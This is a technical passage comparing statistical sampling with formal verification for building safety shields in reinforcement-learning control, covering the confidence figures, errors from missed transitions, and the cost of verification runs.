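| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

A million runs without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the probability of safety is at least about 99.9995 percent. Brorholt and colleagues report this figure for their models of a car's cruise control, a voltage converter and an oil pump. For the ball, they report 99.9999 percent, which would take about five million runs without a failure.

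The shields were more reliable than the transition graphs they came from. In a separate test on the ball, three sample points per variable captured just over 99 percent of random transitions in the coarser grids. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that small errors in the transitions often don't change whether a cell is judged safe. For example, a missing transition does no harm if the cell it leads to is also safe.

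If sampling misses transitions, the method can still produce a shield that shouldn't exist. On the coarsest grid for the voltage converter, sampling two points per variable gave a shield with no failures in the tests. Sampling three points found more transitions, which led the method to reject the initial state, so the first shield existed only because the two-point samples had missed those transitions.

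A few minutes of sampling can also show that a grid is too coarse before a verifier runs on it for 41 hours. A correct verifier would find all the sampled arrows and perhaps more, and extra arrows can only make it harder to keep the agent safe. If the sampled graph has no safe strategy, no correct verifier can prove one on the same grid.

### How the claims compare with a proof

A verifier's proof covers every state, including those that a user or planner picks because they look attractive. A guarantee based on sampling covers all but a small share of states, and only when the states are drawn from the sampling distribution. A loose verifier can reject safe systems, as JuliaReach did with the larger time step, whereas sampling too few states can lead to accepting unsafe ones.

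The case for sampling is strongest where no verifier finishes. The method of Coppola and colleagues only needs to run the network, so the number of runs doesn't depend on the network's size or nonlinearity. Brorholt and colleagues point out that computing exact transitions for their systems amounts to an undecidable problem, and that the verifier took almost two days even on the ball, whose motion between bounces is simple. A guarantee based on runs of the real system also avoids the separate bound on model error that a proof about a network needs.

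If each cell must be sampled separately, the number of samples still grows with the number of cells. With six variables at the ship's resolution of 15 intervals each, the formula of Devonport and colleagues would require about 79 million samples for each input in each of 11 million cells. Sampling whole runs avoids this, but reducing the risk tenfold still requires about ten times as many samples, as with witnesses for rare arrows.

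For many networks, a verifier will succeed on some cells and fail on others. The builder can use samples for the cells where it fails, as long as the graph records whether each missing arrow was ruled out by a proof or is missing only because no sample took it. If a safety verdict depends on even one arrow being absent only from the samples, the whole verdict is statistical.
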